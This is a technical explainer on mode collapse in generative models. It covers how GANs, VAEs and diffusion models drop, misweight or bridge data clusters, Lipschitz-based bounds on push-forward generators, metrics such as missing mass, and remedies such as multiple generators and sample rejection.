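# Mode collapse and unimodal coverage in generative models: how to tell when a model misses clusters in its training data

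## What it means for a generator to miss clusters

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, and produces new samples meant to resemble them. Mode collapse occurs when the model fails to reproduce the variety of its training data. Its samples may be very good, but they cover only part of the range. For example, a model trained on all ten digits might generate convincing 1s and 7s but never a 4.

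Training examples come from a data distribution, which assigns a probability to every region of the space of possible examples. That space is usually large. For example, a greyscale image 28 pixels on a side is a list of 784 numbers, or a single point in 784 dimensions. A modeller can't observe the distribution directly and has only a training set, which is a finite number of draws from it.

A cluster is a region where the data are dense, separated from other dense regions by a sparse one. Pictures of the digit 0, for example, lie close together in one region and pictures of 1 in another, with hardly any real pictures between them. Strictly speaking, a mode is a peak of a density, but people who work on generative models use the word for the whole dense region around the peak, so "mode" and "cluster" mean the same thing. Clusters don't always match human labels. Sevens with a crossbar and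 sevens without may well form two clusters, and a generator can lose one of them while still producing plenty of sevens.

### How noise becomes a sample

A generator starts from a random vector $z$, called the latent variable. It is usually drawn from a standard Gaussian, so each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network $G$ then turns $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. In a push-forward model the network is a fixed function, so the same $z$ always gives the same sample and all the variety in the output comes from $z$. The share of samples in a cluster therefore equals the probability of the set of latent vectors that $G$ maps to it. For a cluster with 30% of the data, that probability should be 0.3. If it is close to zero, the cluster is effectively missing from the output.

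Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks both generate in this way once training is over. They differ in how training finds $G$.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, paired the generator, which they called a decoder, with a second network, the encoder, and named the result a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder takes a real example $x$ and outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian over the latent vectors that could have produced it. Training draws one such vector, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ standard Gaussian noise, passes it to the decoder, and adjusts both networks to raise

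$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder, given $z$, assigns high probability to the original example. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and it grows as the encoder's Gaussian $q(z|x)$ moves away from the standard Gaussian $p(z)$. Together they form a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to $x$. To generate a sample, one draws $z$ from the standard Gaussian and runs only the decoder. The decoder outputs a distribution over samples, but people often keep only its mean, which makes the VAE a push-forward model in the strict sense.

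A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the generator against a discriminator $D$, a network that takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the data rather than from $G$. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

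Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to label real and generated samples correctly and adjusting $G$ so that $D$ makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police. Unlike the VAE's first term, this procedure does not directly reward reproducing any particular training example, and $G$ receives information about the data only through $D$.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the GAN objective reaches its global optimum only when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution, so a generator that drops a cluster is not optimal. At the optimum, the discriminator $D$ outputs one half everywhere. They also proved that training converges to this optimum, assuming that the networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and that the updates act directly on the generator's distribution.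 Actual training adjusts the weights of a finite network instead, so the proof does not apply to it.

### The Helvetica scenario

The same 2014 paper gave the problem its first name, "the Helvetica scenario", in which $G$ maps so many values of $z$ to the same value of $x$ that its samples cannot match the diversity of the data. To avoid this, the paper warns against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. It does not explain the phrase, but a blog post, *the helvetica scenario*, traces it to the pilot of *Look Around You*, a BBC comedy series from 2002.

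"Mode collapse" soon became the usual name. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats the two names as synonyms and describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. Its examples of partial collapse are batches of images that share a colour or texture, or that show different views of the same dog. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains the word "mode" by describing a generator whose samples come from only some of the data's several modes.

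These accounts conflate a property of the map $G$, sending many latent vectors to one point, with a property of the samples, missing a cluster. A generator can miss a cluster without sending any two latent vectors to the same point. For example, it could spread its latent space over two of three clusters, with as much variety inside each as the real data have. Barsha and Eberle (2025), in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid this problem by defining mode collapse broadly as any failure to produce a range of outputs that captures the diversity of the real data. That is the most useful sense for the general term, but the particular failures still need names.

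### The forms of failure

In mode dropping, the simplest of these failures, the generator produces no samples, or almost none, from a cluster in the data. This is easier to notice when the generator misses more of the data. *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) describes the extreme case of a generator that maps every latent vector to a single training point, which is obvious from a few samples because they are all identical. The paper's harder case is a generator that maps almost no latent vectors to the neighbourhood of one point. Each sample may be fine, so the failure has to be detected from the samples that are missing.

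A generator can also produce samples from every cluster but in the wrong proportions, with too few from rare clusters and too many from common ones. There is no sharp line between getting a cluster's proportion wrong and dropping the cluster. A cluster that makes up 20% of the data but 2% of the samples has the wrong proportion, but most people would call it dropped if it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

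Within-cluster collapse is a loss of variety inside a cluster that receives samples. In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) separated it from dropping in a small experiment on two-dimensional data made of several Gaussian clusters. An ordinary GAN missed some of the clusters. Adding a gradient penalty on the discriminator, a standard way to stabilize training, let the GAN reach the missed clusters, but it packed its samples tightly within each. Recall, an estimate of the share of real data that generated samples reach, rose only from 0.184 to 0.267. Their own remedy trains $G$ so that another network can work out which latent vector produced which sample. Used alone, it restored variety within clusters but left some clusters uncovered, with a recall of 0.494. Using both remedies raised recall to 0.957. Because this is a toy problem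 and Lin and colleagues were promoting a method, the results don't show how often either failure occurs in practice, but they do show that fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other.

The last form is bridging, in which generated samples fall in the sparse gaps between clusters. These samples may look like a blend of two kinds of thing, such as half a 3 and half an 8. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) calls this "mode interpolation" and isolates it in one dimension, using a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into a sample over many small denoising steps) trained on data from separate Gaussian clusters. Histograms of 100 million generated samples showed some density in the gaps. The density was much lower between distant neighbours than between close ones, and it was also lower when the training set was larger.

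In unimodal coverage, a generator's samples form one connected region although the data form several clusters. This can happen through dropping, when the generator covers only one cluster, through bridging, when its samples spread across several clusters and the gaps between them, or through a mixture of the two.

Authors define "mode collapse" and "mode dropping" differently, sometimes in nearly opposite ways. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a metric for how well generated samples cover real ones, notes in a footnote that the terminology "varies across prior work" and adds its own usage. It uses "mode dropping" for too few generated samples in regions that the generator does reach, and "mode collapse" for a local surplus of them. Its mode-dropping score excludes real samples that no generated sample comes near, so a cluster that vanishes completely adds nothing to the score, although most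 writers would give this as the standard example of mode dropping. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) connects "mode collapse" with lost variance within modes, which is within-cluster collapse. Two papers that both report less mode collapse may therefore have measured unrelated things.

Three other terms are easy to confuse with mode collapse. One is model collapse, which the blog post on the Helvetica scenario equates with that scenario.

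- Memorisation is the tendency of a generator to reproduce its training examples instead of producing new samples, and van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, found that the form it takes in models such as VAEs differs fundamentally from mode collapse.
- Posterior collapse is a failure of the VAE's encoder, which Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, describes as the convergence of its output to the standard Gaussian whatever the example, so that the latent variable carries no information about the data.
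- Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models that train on the output of earlier models, a term for which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, one of them being the disappearance or blurring together of modes in the real data.

### How much is missing

Counting the clusters that a generator reaches is a crude measure, because a single stray sample makes a cluster count as reached. Setting a threshold on the generator's probability mass in each cluster helps somewhat. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) defines modes as separate regions of the space and distinguishes two kinds of collapse. In hard collapse, the generator's mass in a region falls to zero. In soft collapse, it stays below a chosen fraction of the target's mass for a chosen length of time during generation. But the result depends on the chosen fraction,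 and a generator whose mass stays just above it is not counted as collapsed.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, uses a quantity with no threshold, the missing mass. Let $p_j$ be the share of the data in cluster $j$ and $q_j$ the share of generated samples there. Then

$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j - q_j,\, 0).$$

Each under-supplied cluster adds its shortfall to $M$, and over-supplied clusters add nothing. A cluster that holds 40% of the data but gets 1% of the samples would count as reached, yet it adds 0.39 to $M$. If all the real data lie in clusters, $M$ is also the smallest fraction of the generated samples that would have to move to make every cluster's share correct. Aside from sampling error, an estimate from the samples of how much of the data belongs to some group of clusters will be off by at most $M$.

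Xu splits the total by the way in which the mass went missing:

$$M = \underbrace{\sum_{j:\,q_j = 0} p_j}_{\text{lost support}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j:\,q_j > 0} \max(p_j - q_j,\, 0)}_{\text{misallocated weight}}.$$

Lost support comes from clusters that receive nothing at all. Misallocated weight comes from clusters that receive something, but too little.

If data fall into three clusters with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a generator produces them in shares 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the largest cluster is overrepresented and adds nothing to $M$. The middle cluster is underrepresented and adds 0.2, and the smallest is missing entirely and adds another 0.2, so $M = 0.4$.

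A generator that bridges clusters might put 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of its samples in the three clusters and the remaining 0.4 in the gaps between them. The shortfalls are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so $M$ is again 0.4. Yet no cluster is lost, and the samples that land in clusters are divided among them in nearly the right proportions (one half, one third and one sixth). The problem is that 40% of the generator's samples resemble nothing in the data.

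| | Shares in the clusters | Share between clusters | Lost support | Misallocated weight | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Generator that drops a cluster | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Generator that bridges | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The between-cluster share, $b$, is an addition to the published formula. Xu's procedure assigns every draw to its nearest mode, so the shares $q_j$ always sum to one and no sample can count as lying between clusters. This rule could give a badly wrong result for the bridging generator. Suppose the gaps contain 0.4 of all samples, with 0.2 nearest the largest cluster, 0.1 nearest the middle one and 0.1 nearest the smallest. Nearest-mode assignment then gives shares of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a missing mass of zero.

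With $b$ in the account the books balance. As long as all the real data lie in clusters,

$$M = \sum_j \max(q_j - p_j,\, 0) + b,$$

because whatever the under-supplied clusters lack must have gone either to clusters that have too much or into the gaps. For the generator that drops a cluster, the whole 0.4 went to the largest cluster. For the one that bridges, it all went into the gaps. Real data also have stragglers, though, and where a cluster ends is partly a matter of choice, so the sensible comparison is between $b$ and the share of real examples that fall outside the clusters under the same boundaries.

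Neither $M$ nor $b$ measures collapse within a cluster. A generator that produced only three distinct images, one per cluster, in shares of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, would have $M = 0$ and $b = 0$. Detecting this collapse requires comparing the spread of real and generated samples within each cluster.

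## Why a smooth map from one Gaussian struggles to separate clusters

VAEs and GANs learn in different ways, but they share a limit because both generate by passing a Gaussian latent variable through a continuous network. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with pictures of a bird and a cat. It is hard to see how the bird could turn gradually into the cat without passing through pictures of neither.

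A continuous generator turns the straight line between any two latent vectors into an unbroken path of samples. If the path starts in one cluster and ends in another, it crosses the gap between them. More generally, a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so the possible outputs of a push-forward model always form one connected region, even if the data form several clusters. The model can still cover several clusters while placing very few samples between them. In practice, this constraint matters only if a noticeable share of the samples falls in the gap, or if the generator avoids the gap by leaving out a cluster.

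In the simplest example from Khayatkhoei et al., the data take only two values, −2 and 2, and the latent variable $z$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A perfect generator would output −2 for every negative $z$ and 2 for every positive $z$, with a jump at zero. A continuous network can't make that jump, so its output must pass through the values between −2 and 2, which never occur in the data.

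A steeper ramp does less harm. Steepness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose two clusters lie on either side of a gap 10 units wide, and the Lipschitz constant is 10. The ramp then takes up at least one unit of latent space. If it is exactly one unit wide and centred on zero, 38% of a standard Gaussian falls on it, which leaves 31% for each cluster. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the ramp can be as narrow as 0.1 units, and only 4% falls on it.

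A generator can also produce fewer samples in the gap without becoming steeper, by moving the ramp to where the Gaussian has little probability. The same one-unit ramp centred on $z = 3$ gets only 0.6% of the samples, but the cluster on the far side gets 0.02%, so the generator has effectively dropped it. Khayatkhoei and colleagues describe this trade-off as a reason for mode dropping, since the generator may drop a cluster to reduce the number of unrealistic samples. Whether a model drops a cluster or produces samples in the gap depends on its training objective.

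### How steep the map has to be

Adding dimensions to the latent space does not allow a smaller boundary between regions than a line does. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. Among all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian's probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) has the smallest boundary. The size of a boundary here is the probability in a thin layer around the region, divided by the layer's thickness. For a region of probability $p$, it is at least $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. This lower bound is 0.40 for $p = 0.5$, 0.18 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.03 for $p = 0.01$.

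Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, turned this into a theorem about generators. Let $A$ be any region of the sample space, $P(A)$ the share of generated samples in it, and $P^+(\partial A)$ the size of its boundary, measured in the same way but with the generator's own distribution. Then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(G)\; P^+(\partial A) \;\ge\; \varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(A))\big).$$

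To prove the theorem, we surround the set of latent vectors that $G$ maps into $A$ with a layer of thickness $\varepsilon/\mathrm{Lip}(G)$. $G$ can stretch this thickness to at most $\varepsilon$, so it maps the latent layer into the layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ around $A$. The layer around $A$ therefore holds at least as much probability as the latent layer, and the isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for the latent layer. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives the theorem.

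If the data have nothing at all between two clusters, $A$ can be a region that contains one cluster and ends inside the gap. An exact copy of the data would make the left-hand side zero while the right-hand side stays positive, so no finite Lipschitz constant is enough. For two equal Gaussians with spread $s$ and centres a distance $D$ apart, the gap is thin but not empty. Take $A$ to be the half of the space nearer to one centre. The right-hand side is then $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the data's boundary term at the midpoint is $e^{-D^2/(8s^2)}/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. Dividing one by the other gives

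$$\mathrm{Lip}(G) \;\ge\; s\,\exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{8s^2}\right).$$

With $s = 1$, the minimum is about 7 at $D = 4$, 90 at $D = 6$ and $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $D = 20$.

Salmona and colleagues showed that, in one dimension, the least steep exact map sends each quantile of the Gaussian to the same quantile of the data. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, calculated the slope of this map at its centre and found that it equals the bound. The bound is lower for clusters of unequal size, because the cut between them lies further out in the Gaussian's tail, where there is less probability to carry across the gap. If one cluster has only 10% of the data, the bound falls to 0.44 of its value for equal clusters, and at 1% it falls to 0.07.

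An exact match requires a Lipschitz constant of $5 \times 10^{21}$, but a good approximation requires far less. At $D = 20$, the middle 10 units of the gap contain about three ten-millionths of the real data. By the same theorem, a generator that splits its other samples evenly between the two clusters can limit the share that lands there to 1% with a Lipschitz constant of about 400, or to 0.1% with about 4,000. A network could therefore have a Lipschitz constant many orders of magnitude below the exact bound and still produce samples that nearly always look right.

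Salmona and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the error of a generator with a given Lipschitz constant. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. For two equal clusters separated by an empty gap of width $d$, the error is at least $\Phi(d/2\mathrm{Lip}(G)) - 1/2$. If the Lipschitz constant stays fixed, this bound rises towards one half as the clusters move apart. A generator that reproduces one cluster perfectly and drops the other also has an error of one half.

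### Three models on two clusters

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from two equal one-dimensional Gaussians with spread 1 and centres at $-m$ and $m$, for several values of $m$. The VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator had the same architecture, with 33,537 weights, and the diffusion model's network was about the same size.

At $m = 10$, which means $D = 20$, the VAE produced both clusters but also many samples between them. The GAN put almost no samples between them but missed parts of the clusters. The diffusion model separated the clusters and reproduced their shape.

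The GAN put fewer samples between the clusters than the VAE because its generator became much steeper than the VAE's decoder. Both put about as few samples in the middle half of the space between the centres as the theorem allows for networks of their steepness. So the VAE bridged the clusters because its decoder was too flat, and repositioning the ramp would not have fixed this. As $m$ grew, both networks fell far below the steepness needed for an exact match.

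The diffusion model left fewer samples in the gap than the GAN did, even though its network was flatter than the GAN's generator. According to Salmona and colleagues, this is probably because the model applies its network many times to produce one sample, so the stretching compounds. Their sampler took 1,000 steps, over which a stretch of only 5% per step would compound to a factor of more than $10^{21}$. The model also adds fresh noise at each step, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

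They then varied the steepness of the GAN directly. Spectral normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, rescales a network's weights so that it cannot multiply distances by more than 1. When they applied it to the generator, the GAN put its samples in one cluster instead of spreading them across the gap. They also tried a penalty that pushed the Lipschitz constant towards 5, 15 or 25. As the target rose, the GAN began to produce both clusters, but it also became more likely to lose parts of them. Constraints that stabilise training therefore limit the steepness a generator needs to produce separate clusters.

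Larger networks and longer training helped little. The Lipschitz constant of the VAE's decoder grew roughly linearly with its number of layers and logarithmically with training time, whereas the bound grows exponentially in $D^2$. Adding layers to the GAN mainly made it unstable. Skip connections, which feed the output of one layer to a later one, did not make either network steeper, although one type made the GAN's results vary less between runs.

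Salmona and colleagues repeated the comparison with images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For the first dataset, they took one image of a 3 and one of a 7 and made 10,000 noisy copies of each. The GAN and the VAE failed to generate proper noisy copies. The diffusion model separated the two clusters and recovered their Gaussian shape but produced them in the wrong proportions, a known weakness of diffusion models.

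The second dataset consisted of all the real 3s and 7s. The VAE again generated samples between the two digits. The GAN did not, but its samples covered a narrower range than the data. The diffusion model again got the proportions wrong. All three models still did better than on the noisy copies, perhaps because the clusters were less separate. Along the line the researchers used for comparison, the real 3s and 7s did not form two clearly distinct peaks.

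### Whether real data have such gaps

As that last result suggests, the main limit on the argument is that the theorem matters only for data with sparse gaps. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that whether natural images have such gaps is an open question. They suggest that push-forward models' success in producing good faces when trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, could mean that the faces in the dataset form a single cluster, or at least no well-separated ones. Khayatkhoei and colleagues also say that they assumed, without verifying, that the data were disconnected.

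Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, offered some evidence that image datasets contain separate clusters. They ran images through CLIP, a pretrained image network, grouped the resulting features into clusters with the k-means algorithm, and trained a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart. Its accuracy was 98.1% on MNIST and 93.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This evidence is weak because k-means cuts any cloud of points, even a single round one, into pieces with flat boundaries, and a linear classifier working on the same features can learn those boundaries whether or not there are gaps between the pieces.

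Robotics data that people describe as clustered may not be. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from demonstrations and generate a robot's actions from noise. Several simulation benchmarks are used to test whether such models can represent more than one valid way to act, but Datres and colleagues estimated that these benchmarks average only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct options in a given situation. Plain regression, which always gives one answer, remained competitive on them. On the team's own tissue-grasping task, which had two valid strategies, the regression model averaged the two and never succeeded.

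The bounds on total variation are also loose, so the real difficulty is somewhat greater than they indicate. In the earlier example, with a gap of 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.19. The ramp centred on zero has an error of 0.38, and moving it to the best position reduces this only to 0.34. According to Salmona and colleagues, the bounds are loose mainly because they do not account for the fact that samples in the gap are also missing from the clusters. The difficulty may be greater still for high-dimensional data. The number of dimensions does not appear in the theorem, but distances between images tend to grow with the number of pixels, and the steepness required probably grows with them.

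### More clusters and more general maps

Most clustered data have more than two clusters, and each additional cluster adds boundaries to the latent space. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect on precision, the share of generated samples that fall where real data do. It shows that if a generator has a fixed Lipschitz constant and covers all the clusters, its precision tends to zero as the number of clusters or the distance between them grows. The proof assumes that the generator divides its latent space into equal parts. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 clusters placed far apart, precision fell close to zero.

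A theorem by Milman and Neeman gives the best way to divide the latent space among several clusters. In a space of at least $m - 1$ dimensions, you can split a Gaussian into $m$ equal parts with the smallest total boundary by placing $m$ points at equal distances from each other and assigning every latent vector to the nearest point. With three parts, the boundaries look like a propeller. Issenhuth and colleagues found that trained GANs tend towards this arrangement. Given only the latent vector, a linear model could predict which MNIST digit a GAN would produce with 90% accuracy. When they varied the width of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, its precision had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of this kind of linear prediction.

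Datres and colleagues bounded the number of clusters that can each receive more than a chosen share of the samples. The bound rises with the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the distance between clusters. It is very loose, since with a chosen share of 1%, a ratio of about 0.03 already allows 16 clusters. Their experiments are more informative. The team trained a flow-matching model, which moves noise gradually towards the data along a learned velocity field, on four simulated navigation tasks.

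On the tasks with two and four valid routes, the ratio reached 7.9 and 17.7, and the model produced almost no routes in between. On two tasks with 16 routes, the ratio was only 2.63 and 1.67. The model produced broad regions of invalid routes between the valid ones on those tasks, and it succeeded less than half the time. Because both the number of routes and the steepness differed, these results can't separate their effects. They do show that a model can reach every cluster, or nearly every one, and still fail because it generates invalid samples between them.

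A natural objection to all these bounds is that they assume a single maximum steepness for the whole map, and some generators have no such maximum. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025), which extends the isoperimetric approach to other latent distributions, keeps the assumption. Tam and colleagues removed it. They considered the latent vectors that a map sends into a gap of width $\Delta$, and showed that its steepness there, weighted by the latent probability, must add up to at least

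$$\Delta\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(b)\big),$$

where $b$ is the share of samples on whichever side of the gap has fewer. If few latent vectors go into the gap, the map must be very steep at those few. With a gap of 10, 1% of the samples in it and the rest split evenly, the average steepness there must be about 400, the same figure as before.

This result also applies to normalising flows, which are invertible networks, and to models that generate samples by following a differential equation. It holds whether the model matches the data exactly or only approximately. A steep map is numerically unstable because it magnifies small errors in its input, such as rounding errors.

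### Ways round the limit

Khayatkhoei and colleagues pointed out that a model can produce separate clusters if either the map or the latent space is in separate pieces. They broke up the map by using several generators and picking one at random for each sample. To keep the generators from all learning the same region, they added a training loss that is lower when another network can tell which generator made each sample.

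It is difficult to choose how many generators to use and how often to use each. Some generators still have to bridge clusters if there are too few, while several have to share a cluster if there are too many. Those sharing a cluster may leave parts of it uncovered because the loss forces them apart. Using the generators equally can also give the wrong proportions when the clusters differ in size. Khayatkhoei and colleagues therefore trained the selection probabilities too, so that surplus generators fell out of use.

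They tested this on 20,000 faces mixed with 20,000 bedrooms. A single generator made some images that were part face and part bedroom. Five generators used equally often avoided these blends but produced other images that resembled neither. When the model learned how often to use each generator, it produced separate faces and bedrooms in the most accurate proportions. On both this dataset and MNIST, using the generators equally often gave less accurate proportions than using a single generator.

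The other approach is to start from a latent distribution that already has clusters. DeliGAN (2017) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. Issenhuth and colleagues kept the Gaussian but discarded latent vectors near the boundaries of the equal-distance arrangement, both in training and generation. On CIFAR-10, this raised precision from 72.8% to 74.9% and lowered recall from 62.6% to 59.2%. Both methods require choosing the number of clusters in advance. *Variational Diffusion Autoencoders with Random Walk Sampling* (Li, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid this choice by learning the shape of the latent distribution from distances between training examples. Tam and colleagues suggest a change of coordinates that moves the clusters closer together, but it requires a formula for the data's density, which a training set alone does not provide.

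Rejecting samples from the steep part of the map is simpler, because it works on a generator that is already trained. Tanielian and colleagues estimated the steepness at each latent vector by changing the vector slightly and measuring how much the output moved, then threw away the samples with the highest values. On a toy dataset of nine Gaussians, keeping the flattest 70% gave almost perfect precision. On MNIST, the samples from steep regions included ambiguous digits, such as shapes between a 0 and a 6. Their comparison with the other two remedies, on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, gave these percentages:

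| | Precision, digits | Recall, digits | Precision, clothing | Recall, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 91.2 | 93.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| One generator, flattest 80% kept | 93.3 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| Mixture of Gaussians as latent distribution | 89.0 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| Several generators | 93.4 | 92.3 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

Rejection raised precision and lowered recall on both datasets. Some of the samples it removes are good ones from steep parts of the map. It also cannot restore a cluster that the generator has dropped, because it only discards samples.

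## How variational autoencoders place samples between clusters

In the two-cluster experiment by Salmona and colleagues, the VAE filled the gap between the clusters with samples, while the GAN mostly avoided it. Much of the difference comes from their training objectives. A VAE's objective heavily penalises leaving out a cluster but only weakly penalises putting samples in empty space.

### One training step

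For each training image $x$, the decoder receives $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the encoder and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Because all the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, we can calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the result, so the encoder can learn together with the decoder. The decoder's output distribution is often a Gaussian centred on an image $G(z)$ with variance $s^2$ in every pixel.

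The objective $\mathcal{L}$ from the first section is known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, its reconstruction term is $-\|x - G(z)\|^2/2s^2$ plus a constant. The divergence term, which counts against the total, adds up

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2\right)$$

over the latent coordinates. It is zero only if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and an encoder that gives those values for every image tells the decoder nothing. Good reconstruction requires different images to have different means and small standard deviations, both of which raise the divergence, so training has to balance the two terms.

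The "evidence" is the probability $p(x)$ that the whole model gives to the image. It is related to the objective by

$$\log p(x) = \mathcal{L} + \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)),$$

where $p(z|x)$ is the exact distribution of the latent vectors that could have produced $x$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ can't exceed $\log p(x)$. Training a VAE is therefore an approximate way of maximising the likelihood of the data.

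### What maximum likelihood penalises

Maximising the average log-likelihood is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_{\text{model}}(x)],$$

because the first term inside the average doesn't depend on the model. The average runs over real data. If the model gives a cluster almost no probability, every real example in that cluster adds a large penalty. Samples in empty space cost something only indirectly, since the probability they use up is no longer available for the clusters.

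Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the model's samples. It heavily penalizes samples where the data have almost no density, but it penalizes a missed cluster very little because the model never generates anything there.

Suppose the data are an equal mixture of $N(-3, 1)$ and $N(3, 1)$, where the second number is the variance, and the model is a single Gaussian. Minimising forward KL gives the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data, $N(0, 10)$. About 36% of its samples fall within 1.5 of 0, the midpoint between the clusters, compared with about 7% of the data. Minimising reverse KL gives a Gaussian that fits only one cluster, almost exactly $N(-3, 1)$ or $N(3, 1)$.

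| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Share within 1.5 of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 10)$ | 0.46 | 0.94 | 36% |
| $N(3, 1)$ | 8.3 | 0.69 | 7% |

The reverse KL from dropping half the data is 0.69, or $\log 2$, and it stays the same however far apart the clusters are. The forward KL from dropping a cluster is 8.3 here and would be about 99 if the centres were at −10 and 10.

A VAE is much more flexible than one Gaussian. It is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, one for each value of $z$, so it can form separate peaks. The example shows only the direction of the error. Under forward KL, a model that can't match the data exactly will tend to cover too much, by an amount that depends on the networks and the prior.

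### Latent regions that training never reached

A variational autoencoder generates a sample by decoding a latent vector $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, called the prior. During training, however, the decoder receives only latent vectors that the encoder produced from real examples. The distribution of those vectors over the whole training set is the aggregate posterior, $q(z)$. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) defines a prior hole as a region with high probability under the prior and low probability under the encoded data. Generation often draws from such regions, where the decoder has had little or no training.

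With squared error, the decoder's best output at any latent point $z$ is an average of the training examples, each weighted by how likely the encoder is to map it to $z$. Between the latent regions of two clusters, this average blends examples from both. Where the encoder maps almost no examples, training barely constrains the output, but a continuous decoder still produces intermediate images as $z$ moves from one cluster's region to the other's.

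In the previous section's example, the data take only the values −2 and 2. Suppose the encoder sends −2 to a Gaussian with mean −0.9 and 2 to a Gaussian with mean 0.9, each with standard deviation 0.44. The encoded data then have mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior. The decoder with the smallest squared error is $G(z) = 2\tanh(4.7z)$, and its output lies between −1 and 1 whenever $z$ is within 0.12 of zero. Encoded training examples have $z$ in that range 2.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for draws from the prior. So about 9% of generated samples fall in the middle half of the gap between −2 and 2, where there are no data.

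The objective does little to close such holes. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) rewrites the divergence term, averaged over the data, as

$$I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first part is the mutual information, which measures how much $z$ reveals about $x$, and the second is the mismatch between the encoded data and the prior. The mismatch is averaged over encoded data, so a region that the encoder never uses adds little to it. If a tenth of the prior's probability lies in such regions and the prior is proportional to $q(z)$ everywhere else, the mismatch is only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. By comparison, *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a whole divergence term of 12.3 for a standard VAE trained on MNIST.

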